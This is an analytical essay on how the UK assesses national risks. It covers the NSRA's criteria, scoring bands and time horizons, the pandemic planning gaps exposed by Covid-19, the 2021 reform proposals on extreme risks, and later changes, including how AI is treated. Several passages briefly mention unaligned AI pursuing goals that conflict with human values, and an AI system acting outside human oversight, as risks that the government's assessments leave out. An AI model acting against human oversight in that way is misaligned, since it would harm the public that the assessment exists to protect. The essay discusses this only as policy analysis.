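# Reforming the UK National Security Risk Assessment to cover extreme risks, including AI

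## How the UK assesses national risks

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, including how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, runs the process and publishes a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR). Both documents cover floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts, bank failures and pandemics, and officials use them to decide what the country should prepare for. In its 2021 report "Future Proof", the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, argued that the assessment left out future and low-probability risks, including those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the assessment includes such risks depends on its rules, most of which predate the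 report.

The NSRA in its present form dates from 2019. Until then, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, officials kept two classified assessments. The National Risk Assessment, first produced in 2005, covered emergencies at home, while an earlier NSRA, first produced in 2010, covered wider threats to national security, including events abroad. Two senior officials wrote in the foreword to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* that a single framework would let the government directly compare malicious and non-malicious risks, both domestic and international.

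The government has published a risk register since 2008. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) covered 89 risks. Its successor, published on 14 July 2026, has 95, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The register omits some of what is in the classified NSRA. The government merges some sensitive risks into groups and plots only each group's average position, and it leaves a few others out altogether. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, describes the omissions as a small number of cases, withheld for national security or commercial reasons. A risk missing from the register is therefore probably missing from the NSRA too, but nobody outside government can be sure.

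The register covers only acute risks, which are discrete events that would need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. The government separately assesses chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the UK's economy, society, way of life or national security.

### From a proposal to a place on the matrix

Much of the detail about the classified method comes from pages of the 2019 assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence. To be included, a scenario had to be a civil emergency as defined by the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or another serious threat to national security. It also had to have a credible possibility of happening within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 probability in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry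 it out and that the country was vulnerable to it. The harm had to be large enough to make the response a major challenge.

Another criterion was that each scenario should represent a wider class of events, so officials tried not to list several with very similar consequences.

A department that wanted to add a risk wrote a rationale and cited its sources. The proposal then went to a cross-government steering group chaired by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment at the time). The group considered whether the scenario had consequences that no listed risk captured, whether it was significantly more likely than listed risks with similar consequences, and where it would probably fall on the final matrix. Proposals that fell short went onto a list of "risks under review". A proposal could fail because the risk's probability was below the threshold,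 its impact would not stretch central government, it resembled a more likely risk, or there was not enough evidence to assess it. A risk with no track record could therefore be excluded for lack of evidence, however severe it might be.

A lead government department is responsible for each risk that gets through. The Department for Transport is responsible for rail accidents, for example, and the Department of Health and Social Care for pandemics. The lead department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. This keeps planning proportionate and the comparison fair, since otherwise one department might submit its best case and another its worst. The scenario is not a forecast. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill, and the government expects that a real pandemic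 could turn out better or worse.

Next the owner estimates the chance that the scenario happens at least once within the time horizon, the number of years the assessment covers. For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn those judgements into one percentage so that a cyber attack can be compared with a storm. The percentage applies to the written scenario, not to the risk in general. For example, rivers flood somewhere in Britain most years, but the river flood scenario in the UK government's 2026 guide is a two-week flood that hits a large urban area.

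The owner scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The Cabinet Office combines these scores into one. The scoring focuses on harm within the UK, even for events overseas.

These are the bands in the UK government's 2025 register. Each scenario gets separate scores for likelihood and impact, so the second column is unrelated to the two to its right.

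| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions of pounds |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions of pounds |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions of pounds |
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |

The top impact band also includes more than 2,000 casualties. The figures are examples of harm at each score, and a scenario need not match all of them. Each likelihood band is about five times the one below it, and the top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely. The impact scale has no upper limit, and the likelihood scale has no lower limit. A disaster that kills 1,500 people and one that kills 800,000 therefore both score 5 for deaths, and a scenario with a 1 in 600 chance shares the lowest likelihood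 band with one at 1 in 50,000.

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the scores. They fill gaps in the evidence, point out where it is uncertain and help resolve inconsistencies between departments. The 2019 assessment had standing expert groups on subjects such as cyber security, economics and behavioural science, though only the most cross-cutting risks went through independent review. By the time of the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials had added a group to consider how each scenario would affect vulnerable people. Scores also have a confidence rating, shown in the register as lines extending from the plotted point.

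That uncertainty can be large. Failure of the water supply moved from the lowest impact score in the 2025 matrix to the highest in 2026, because further analysis pointed to much heavier disruption of essential services.

The last step is to plot each scenario on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. A pandemic currently sits in the top impact row and the 5–25% column, which makes it one of the most serious risks on the grid.

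### What a listing leads to

A scenario's place on the grid affects how officials plan for it. Under the 2019 method, risks in the red zone were likely to need their own plans, while generic planning was enough for risks with limited or moderate impacts. Officials decided case by case how to plan for severe but less likely risks. Generic planning means preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and it includes national stockpiles and expert response teams. Each entry in the register also includes the capabilities that responders would probably need.

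The lead department is responsible for planning, and for managing the response if the emergency is too big for local services. The Cabinet Office coordinates but doesn't command. Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, described it to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry as a "co-ordinating" body, and it was not in charge of how well other departments prepared. Preparedness therefore depends heavily on the lead department. Ministers also test plans through a National Exercising Programme.

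The classified assessment also goes to local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and other local responders. England has 38 forums and Wales has 4, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalent bodies. The forums write community risk registers for their own areas using the national method. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for instance, has the same five likelihood bands as the national matrix. The public register is for others who have to plan, mainly businesses, charities and academics.

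### The time horizon before 2022

Official risk documents from before 2022 used different time horizons. The National Risk Assessment covered the next five years, as did the public register up to and including the 2017 edition. The original NSRA covered the next 20 years. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes it as an extension of the existing approach to that longer period and to events overseas.

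The 2019 merger kept neither figure. From then until the 2022 edition, the NSRA included a risk only if it was a credible possibility within the next two years. Officials scored each risk's likelihood over just one year, as shown in the matrix in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020), which draws on the 2019 assessment.

The merger barely changed the annual probability threshold. Before it, officials excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring over five years. That is about 1 in 100,000 a year if spread evenly, the same rate as in 2019. The shorter horizon made little difference for hazards with a steady rate, such as earthquakes, but it could matter for a risk that was still developing. The government later changed the horizon again.

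### The disease scenarios before Covid-19

The method's hardest test was the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. Every assessment since 2005 had ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in 2018, his first briefing gave a 3% annual chance of a flu pandemic and 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. Officials had therefore considered pandemics and had not underestimated how many people one could kill.

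The problem was the choice of scenarios. The assessments contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry compared. For pandemic flu, planners assumed 750,000 deaths in the 2014 and 2016 assessments and 820,000 in the 2019 assessment. For a new disease other than flu, they assumed 200 deaths in 2014, between 101 and 1,000 in 2016, and 200 in 2019.

The public figure was lower still. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies 2017 edition* (2017), the last edition before the pandemic, estimated that an emerging infectious disease could give several thousand people symptoms and cause "up to 100 fatalities", compared with 20,000 to 750,000 for pandemic flu. (The 2015 edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, has a similar estimate of some 100 deaths from around 2,000 infections.) "Future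 Proof", a 2021 report, attributes the 2017 estimate only to "the most recent" register, which is misleading because the most recent edition by then was from 2020 and its estimate for such outbreaks is "hundreds of deaths". By the middle of December 2020, Covid-19 was on the death certificates of 76,287 people in the UK.

The low estimate came from severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003 and did not become a pandemic. In 2013 the government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens called an outbreak like that likely, but cautioned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The health department nonetheless based its scenario only on SARS. In the 2019 version, it also assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The flu scenario, by contrast, left out the effect of any countermeasures.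 Neither scenario covered a new virus that spread as widely as flu but that testing, tracing and isolation might slow.

The preference for representative scenarios helps to explain why nobody filled the gap. Officials assumed that flu could represent every pandemic, so a second scenario of the same size would have looked like a duplicate. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said in *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic."

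The Inquiry rejected the idea that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, since there had already been warnings from SARS and a later coronavirus disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The planners did have reasons to focus on flu. Experts across the Western world advised that it was the greatest large-scale health threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. Hammond told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, and that the secretariat did not have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. A plan for flu should also overlap a good deal with a plan for any other virus that spreads through the air, but planners who expected an unstoppable flu had little reason to build the mass testing and tracing that was missing.

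There may not have been a plan even for the smaller scenario. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly included an assurance that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014, which two health agencies had drawn up for their own part in a response. The Inquiry was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

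## The 2021 proposals for extreme risks

CLTR published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) in June 2021, when outside experts were already reviewing the NSRA's method for the government. *Future Proof* defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with a global reach. Some of these are global catastrophic risks, which could cause significant loss of life or value across the world. The report gave disasters that kill 10% or more of humanity as a rough guide to their scale. Others are existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

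Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the proposals for the NSRA in a chapter on risk management. He and a colleague, Caroline Baylon, had interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants, mostly before Covid-19. Hilton thought the UK assessed risks very well compared with other countries, but he criticised particular rules.

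### Three criticisms of the NSRA

Hilton's chapter begins with the future and low-probability risks that the NSRA tended to leave out. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which he sent to a House of Lords committee in February 2021, he blamed these omissions on the two-year horizon, the 1 in 100,000 threshold and a habit of judging likelihood from recent events. His clearest example is volcanic ash. An Icelandic eruption in April 2010 led 12 European countries to close 300 airports, according to the committee's December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Officials added volcanic ash to the national assessment only in 2012, although there was plenty of evidence from Icelandic eruptions in the 1700s.

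The second criticism is that nobody had clearly defined the reasonable worst-case scenario. "Reasonable" could mean that the scenario was plausible, or that the government could reasonably be expected to prepare for it. Hilton found evidence of the second meaning in what the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs in 2011. Planners had considered a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it. They thought this almost impossible to prepare for, so they based the scenario on the 1918 Spanish flu, which the health service could reasonably plan for. That may be a sensible way to set a planning target, but officials were plotting the results on one grid as if they measured how bad each risk was.

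Hilton suggested writing two scenarios for each risk. One would assume no countermeasures, so that officials could compare risks fairly. The other would include countermeasures and show the remaining harm, which ministers have in effect decided to accept. This would have exposed the mismatch in the disease scenarios before Covid-19, of which only the SARS one allowed for countermeasures.

Finally, the NSRA had no robust assessment of vulnerability, meaning how well the country could cope with each scenario. Ord and colleagues wanted regular ratings of how fast each threat would develop and of existing defences and crisis plans. To rate a plan, such as the national plan for SARS, officials would have had to locate it first.

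### The £8.3 million package

"Future Proof" also proposes who should manage extreme risks, using a private-sector model called the three lines of defence. The first line would be small Risk Ownership Units, of two to six civil servants each, inside government departments. The second would be an Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account, which the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could not do. The third would be an independent National Extreme Risks Institute, accountable to Parliament, whose staff would have security clearance to read confidential material. It would publish its own report alongside each NSRA.

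The package would cost £8.3 million a year. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021) splits this into £4.12 million to run the three lines and £4.14 million for the Chief Risk Officer to spend on initial changes. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's more detailed version for the Lords committee, puts the eight departmental units at £2.08 million, the central office and its 11 staff at just under £1 million, and the institute and its 13 staff at £1.02 million.

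The 2021 proposals compared these sums with the cost of Covid-19, which they put at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. At that cost, the £8.3 million package would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another such loss by 0.003 percentage points. But the £300 billion counts only the rise in the forecast government deficit, and the £8.3 million would pay mostly for staff and first steps. Any stockpiles or infrastructure that the new bodies recommended would cost far more.

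### What the reformers asked for on AI

The AI chapter of "Future Proof" divides the risks from existing kinds of AI into misuse (such as fake videos for political disruption), accidents (such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings) and structural risks (such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power). It also says that a future human-level AI would be an extreme risk if its goals did not match human values.

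The five recommendations on AI were to track AI progress, bring technical experts into government, stress-test AI systems, keep AI out of systems that control nuclear weapons, and change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons. They did not include adding AI to the NSRA.

The related submissions didn't propose an AI entry either. Hilton wanted the NSRA to include low-probability and emerging risks in general, and mentioned new technologies as an example of what the two-year horizon missed. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, a Cambridge submission to the Cabinet Office that September. They asked the government to keep global catastrophic and existential risks within the scope of any risk assessment process. Their examples of existential risks included unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning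 a broadly capable AI whose goals conflict with human ones.

Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (February 2022) wrote in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* that AI and pandemics were the most likely causes of an existential catastrophe, but they again asked for better tracking and more expertise on AI. The House of Lords committee took evidence on AI but did not mention it in its list of changes to the NSRA.

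The reformers wanted rules that would allow the assessment to include risks like AI, and left officials to decide which risks to list. A department would still have had to propose AI as a risk. One of Ord's eight units, an AI Risk Unit of three officials in the business department, would have been a natural body to propose it.

### A longer time horizon

The reformers were also vague about how far ahead the NSRA should look. Hilton called two years inadequate but gave no alternative figure, and Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer asked for a timeline "well beyond two years". The House of Lords committee, however, recommended a five-year horizon, with officials reassessing every risk annually and fast-changing ones more often. Chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most significant risks would get an extra assessment covering 15 years.

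The committee had ties to the reformers. Two of its members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had endorsed "Future Proof", and Hilton had worked for Rees on the campaign to set up the committee. But it heard 85 witnesses and checked its conclusions against a restricted version of the NSRA.

Roger Hargreaves, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year horizon. He told the committee that officials could give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period because they were less certain how it would develop over a longer one. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

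The horizon matters if, for example, one risk has the same chance of happening every year, while another starts at half that chance and doubles each year.

| Invented risk | Chance within two years | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: 0.1% every year | about 0.2% | about 0.5% |
| Growing: 0.05% in the first year, doubling yearly | about 0.15% | about 1.5% |

Over two years the steady risk looks more likely, but over five years the growing one is three times as likely and moves up two likelihood bands on the current scale. A longer horizon changes the order of risks only when some of them are growing or shrinking. It makes no difference to the ranking of earthquakes or asteroids, but it could matter a lot for AI or engineered diseases.

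However, assessors have to estimate the growth, the kind of uncertainty that worried Hargreaves. If the doubling in the example continued, the yearly chance would pass 100% in the twelfth year, within the committee's 15 years. Nobody could extend a trend like that for long, and a small change in the assumed growth rate would change the ranking. A 15-year assessment is probably more useful as a description of what could happen than as a score.

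Another, simpler reason for a longer horizon is that some defences, such as those against floods, take years to plan and build, as Hilton noted. A government that looks only two years ahead may start too late even if it has ranked every risk correctly.

### Unlikely but enormous disasters

Even with a longer horizon, the 1 in 100,000 threshold would still exclude a risk whose chance is always tiny. Hilton objected to the threshold because some unlikely disasters could kill millions of people in the UK but be cheap to prepare for. His example was a volcanic eruption large enough to stop food production worldwide. The government could prepare for one by stockpiling mushroom spores and bacteria that people could grow on wood and eat.

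The argument compares average deaths per year. A hypothetical disaster with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing two million people would cause an average of 10 deaths a year. An accident with a 1% chance each year of killing 100 people would cause an average of one. The threshold would exclude the disaster but include the accident.

It is less clear that the threshold would exclude AI. The table below takes some of Ord's estimates of existential risk, which he called rough and personal, and spreads each one evenly over the century.

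| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 950 |

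On these figures, the natural risks fall below the threshold and nuclear war is right on it. Engineered pandemics and AI are far above it, AI by a factor of about 100. The risk may not be spread evenly over the years, and a risk from technology that doesn't exist yet could be near zero at first. The table also covers only existential catastrophes, and smaller disasters with the same causes would be more likely. Still, if Ord's estimate for AI is right, AI is not a low-probability risk by the NSRA's standard. The two-year horizon and the demand for evidence would be bigger obstacles to including it in the assessment.

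The impact scale causes a different problem for risks that are on the list, because its open-ended top band covers both thousands of deaths and millions. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would score 7 or 8 if the scale, which stops at 5, continued in the same pattern. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity, the guide figure in "Future Proof", would kill about 6.7 million people in the UK if the losses fell evenly, and would score 10. The departments' written scenarios include estimates of deaths, but someone who looks only at the grid won't see them.

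The reformers had disasters of different sizes in mind. Hilton's definition of an extreme risk started at thousands of deaths, and the House of Lords committee's included events that did widespread damage in a single region. Many risks already on the register would count as extreme under those definitions, but few would kill anywhere near 10% of humanity.

The committee nonetheless agreed with Hilton that the NSRA was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. It also concluded that officials could not accurately quantify the likelihood of many risks, and that the grid might therefore create false confidence. It wanted officials to keep the grid but add a second one that plotted impact against vulnerability.

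### Objections to listing extreme risks

In its 2021 call for evidence on national resilience, the government suggested that it might "not be practicable" to plan for existential risks that were statistically unlikely. Maas and colleagues replied that the American and European space agencies prepare for asteroid strikes, even though the chance of a large one this century is perhaps one in a million. They added that many extreme risks are not so unlikely over a lifetime. One model put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year, which would give a child born in 2021 a nearly 60% chance of experiencing one. This is a good reason to take nuclear war seriously, but not to rank it higher relative to other risks, since the chance of a flood also accumulates over a lifetime.

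A harder objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. The Lords committee noted that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Hilton saw this as an argument against the threshold, because the threshold made assessors exclude risks based on a guess. He preferred to ask how vulnerable the country was, which doesn't require a probability. But if a weak estimate is not enough to exclude a risk, officials need some other way to limit the list. The reformers also relied on uncertain estimates, since Ord's one in six was part of his case for the whole package.

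The list of risks was already growing. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), David Blagden, who teaches international security at the University of Exeter, counted 15 categories in the 2010 assessment, 20 in 2015 and 38 in the 2020 register. More entries mean more work for the same officials, and speculative risks could take time away from urgent ones. The Lords committee found the NSRA too long to be useful, yet it asked for several scenarios per risk as well as the 15-year assessments.

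It proposed planning mainly for consequences that many risks share, and keeping a short list of very high-consequence risks that need their own plans. Planning for shared consequences would save effort, because a plan for a long power cut is useful whether a storm or a cyber attack causes it. It helps less with existential risks, which by definition leave no chance of recovery. Maas and colleagues pointed out that prevention is what matters for those risks.

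Some critics thought that the three lines of defence would create another isolated institution. Ord and colleagues replied that the main problem was a lack of accountability, not of coordination, and that without a Chief Risk Officer, urgent business would always take priority over risk management. They proposed an oversight committee to connect the three lines. As a lighter option, they suggested giving the institute's audit role to the National Audit Office, though that office would lack the institute's expertise. The concern about isolation is partly justified for AI, because their plan divided responsibility for it among at least three units: one in the business department, one in the Ministry of Defence and one in the national research funding body.

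Blagden criticised national risk assessment itself, which he thought could not be as objective as it looked. Ministers don't want a disaster to prove them wrong, so they add risks or broaden the categories. In the 2015 assessment, "instability overseas" could cover almost anything, and terrorism could mean the murder of one soldier or a nuclear attack on a city. He told the House of Lords committee that a register that covers everything sets no priorities. A general entry for "AI" would also be too broad, so anyone who wanted to list AI would have to choose a particular scenario.

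Blagden wanted the government to keep the register public but state prominently that it could not predict the future. He also wanted ministers to take responsibility for their priorities. The reformers' proposed institute might have helped make the register's limits clear by giving a second opinion, as the Paul Scherrer Institute does on Switzerland's risk assessment. Its experts would still have had to rely on judgement for any risk without a track record.

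## What the government changed from 2022 to 2025

The government replied to the House of Lords committee on 17 March 2022. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) rejected only two of the committee's 30 recommendations, and neither was about the NSRA. One would have made infrastructure operators publish continuity plans, and the other would have paid emergency volunteers for missed work. The government agreed to judge some risks over a longer period, update the NSRA more often and write several scenarios for some risks. It postponed a decision on a Chief Risk Officer and gave no answer on the 15-year assessments.

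Much of the advice on method came from the Royal Academy of Engineering. In January 2021, five months before CLTR published "Future Proof", the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Academy to review the 2019 NSRA. *Building resilience* lists the Academy's 13 recommendations. The Academy wanted officials to assess long-term challenges separately, consider a range of scenarios for each risk, reassess fast-changing risks more often and put less weight on likelihood, which they often could not estimate with confidence. Its most radical suggestion was to pilot, on a single risk, a grid that plotted impact against preparedness.

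### Five years for accidents, two for attacks

Officials finished the first NSRA under the revised method in autumn 2022. Its contents are classified, but the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) describes the method. Officials now assess non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, over five years, and malicious risks, such as attacks, over two. Under the 2019 method, they scored the likelihood of both over one year.

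The Lords committee had asked for a five-year horizon for every risk. The Cabinet Office replied that estimates for malicious risks became too uncertain beyond two years, a narrower version of Hargreaves's argument about all risks. The same horizons seem to have applied in July 2026, when the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), gave the period as "the next two to five years".

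The government lengthened the time horizons but kept the old likelihood bands, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The table shows the effect on an invented risk with a 0.08% chance of happening each year.

| Period over which officials judge the risk | Chance in that period | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| One year (all risks, 2019 method) | 0.08% | 1 |
| Two years (malicious risks since 2022) | about 0.16% | 1 |
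| Five years (non-malicious risks since 2022) | about 0.4% | 2 |

An accident and an attack that are equally likely in a given year can therefore appear in different columns of the grid. The shared scale makes accidents look up to two and a half times as likely as attacks with the same yearly chance, although the UK Government describes it as a "like-for-like comparison".

The change also left out some of the growing risks for which a longer horizon matters most. Officials still look only two years ahead for malicious risks, such as the deliberate release of an engineered disease. They would also look two years ahead for an attack that used AI, but five years ahead for an AI accident.

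### Very unlikely events

The longer horizon made the grid slightly better at separating rare accidents and natural hazards by likelihood. The lowest band used to contain every risk with less than a 1 in 500 chance per year. For non-malicious risks, that threshold is now about 1 in 2,500 per year.

A low likelihood does not keep a risk off the register. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security*, five risks in the 2023 edition had the highest impact score. Two of them, a civil nuclear accident and a radiation release from a nuclear site overseas, had a likelihood of under 0.2%. However, both are familiar kinds of accident with a known history.

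It is unclear whether officials still use the 1 in 100,000 threshold, the rule that Hilton criticised most. The 2023 register gives no minimum probability when it explains how officials choose risks, but the classified guidance may still have one. Officials still discount "highly unlikely variations" when they write each scenario. They also still plot likelihood against impact, and have not replaced that grid with the Academy's alternative or added the committee's second grid.

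### Frequent updates, slow progress on scenarios

The government was meant to produce the NSRA every two years, but three passed between the 2019 and 2022 assessments. In its 2022 reply, the government promised a "live" process in which officials would update the risks that needed it most. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published in January, was the first public edition to draw on this process. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025), by July 2025 officials were updating the NSRA several times a year and could reassess a risk whenever new evidence or a real emergency justified it.

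The move from a fixed two-year cycle to more frequent updates is one of the clearest improvements. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended that the timing of reviews depend on how sensitive a risk was to changes in technology and society. A fixed two-year cycle suits earthquakes much better than AI. More frequent updates let officials correct a short-range estimate before it is badly out of date, though they do not extend how far ahead the assessment looks.

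The government has been much slower to move beyond a single scenario for each risk. In March 2022 it agreed to include several scenarios where this would reduce uncertainty and where different versions of a risk would need different responses. But the 2023 register still generally has one reasonable worst-case scenario per risk. For pandemics, officials replaced the flu scenario with one that covers a broader range of diseases. This fixes the specific mistake made before Covid-19, but planners still work from one pandemic scenario.

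The Academy had explained that a single scenario can hide the total likelihood of a risk, because the risk can happen in many ways, each with its own likelihood and impact. Different versions of a risk may also need different defences, as SARS and flu did.

In its 2024 Module 1 report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the same reliance on single worst-case scenarios and recommended a wider range. The Cabinet Office responded to the Inquiry's criticisms of risk assessment partly by promising a new measure of national resilience, which would help officials judge how prepared the country was but would not give them more scenarios. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing the NSRA method to "consider multiple risk-scenarios", with changes to follow from 2027, five years after the government first accepted the idea. The classified assessment may already contain more scenarios than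 the public one, but the continuing review suggests there are still too few.

### Why chronic risks got a separate assessment

Before 2022, officials put acute and chronic risks on the same grid. The 2020 register plotted antimicrobial resistance (the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure) and several kinds of organised crime alongside storms and transport accidents. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that officials struggled to write worst-case scenarios for chronic risks, which are not single events, or to put a figure on their impact. Chronic risks also confused local planners, and some people the Academy consulted likened the assessment to "comparing apples and oranges". The Academy recommended a "separate but linked" process for chronic risks.

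The government first planned to treat chronic risks separately within the NSRA. By the time of the 2023 register, it had decided to set up a different process for them instead. It left chronic risks out of the register to make the document more useful to emergency planners.

The change also interrupted a project that might have connected chronic and acute risks. In July 2022 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and long-term trends, announced *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* (UK Government, 2022), a study of how such trends would interact with some of the acute risks in the NSRA. The study was the closest thing to the 15-year assessments the committee had proposed. By February 2024 officials had paused it while they worked on the new process for chronic risks. In their notice of the pause, officials promised interim results "in the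 near future" and listed AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as examples of chronic risks.

But a subject can be on both lists. The register includes terrorist attacks, cyber attacks and outbreaks of animal disease, while the chronic risks include long-term changes in terrorism, cyber threats and animal disease. So calling AI a chronic risk did not stop anyone from proposing a sudden AI emergency for the NSRA. The ministerial foreword to the 2023 register mentioned that AI brought risks, but none of the 89 risks in the register was about AI.

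### The Chronic Risks Analysis

In July 2025, the government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first separate assessment of chronic risks and a public version of a classified document. It lists 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. Only 25 have entries, because the analysis of end-to-end encryption was still under review.

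None of the risks has a score for likelihood or impact. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which developed the method together, thought probability estimates were less useful for problems already under way that affected many parts of society. They first gathered evidence from published research and asked experts to challenge it. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to explore how each risk might develop. Finally, they mapped how the risks affected one another.

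On the map, the weakening of international institutions directly affects the largest number of other risks and vulnerabilities, because it makes cooperation harder on everything from climate change to the regulation of new technologies. Threats from hostile states have the most connections overall, including links to 11 acute risks. These counts do not measure harm, so ministers cannot use the analysis to judge whether AI is a bigger problem than, for example, plant pests.

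The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, cyber attacks, privacy, job losses and inequality. It also links AI to an acute risk already on the register, because terrorists or others could use a frontier model to help design a biological weapon. The longer-term uncertainties include how many jobs AI will displace and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

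The entry leaves out loss of control. It mentions that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but none of its possible futures includes an AI system acting outside human oversight. Compared with the AI chapter of "Future Proof", it covers misuse and the effects on society fairly well but has little on accidents. It has nothing on a human-level AI whose goals conflict with human values, the one AI risk that "Future Proof" called extreme.

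Classifying a risk as chronic also creates far fewer duties than classifying it as acute. Each risk in the NSRA has a lead government department that must plan for it, and the Cabinet Office checks the government's response capabilities in a regular National Capabilities Assessment. The Chronic Risks Analysis creates no comparable duties. It is meant to complement existing plans, and says that the measures it describes "may not represent current government policy". For AI, these measures include the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

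Readers get instructions for a workshop rather than requirements. They pick several chronic risks, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, imagine the consequences over up to 20 years and choose their three most important responses. This could be a good exercise, but nobody has to do it or report the results.

The Cabinet Office argues that chronic risks need policy changes rather than emergency plans, which lets the government act before a crisis. That is a good reason to treat climate change or an ageing population differently from a flood. The argument is less convincing for a risk that could also cause a sudden emergency, because the government would need an emergency plan too. Officials update the NSRA continually, while the next Chronic Risks Analysis is due only before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

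### Leadership and outside scrutiny

The UK Government set out its wider reforms in the Resilience Framework of December 2022, a plan for the years to 2030. It created a Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office and promised an annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience. It also promised that by 2030 every risk, "including complex and catastrophic risks", would have a clear owner. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought this would be a major improvement if done thoroughly.

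The framework also created a Head of Resilience, who would guide good practice, set guidance and encourage departments to meet standards. This role is much weaker than the Chief Risk Officer that "Future Proof" proposed. In its 2022 reply, the government had worried that such a post might make departments less accountable for their own risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was still calling for a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute in 2023.

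By 2025 the government's system for checking preparedness somewhat resembled the three lines of defence. Departments check themselves, the Cabinet Office checks them, and a third tier audits the results. But the Cabinet Office calls this the industry standard and cites the government's own risk handbook, so the resemblance doesn't show that "Future Proof" had any influence. The third tier had barely begun, and the Cabinet Office planned to strengthen it with a team in the Government Office for Science that would look for weaknesses in plans. That team would be inside government, unlike the institute proposed in "Future Proof".

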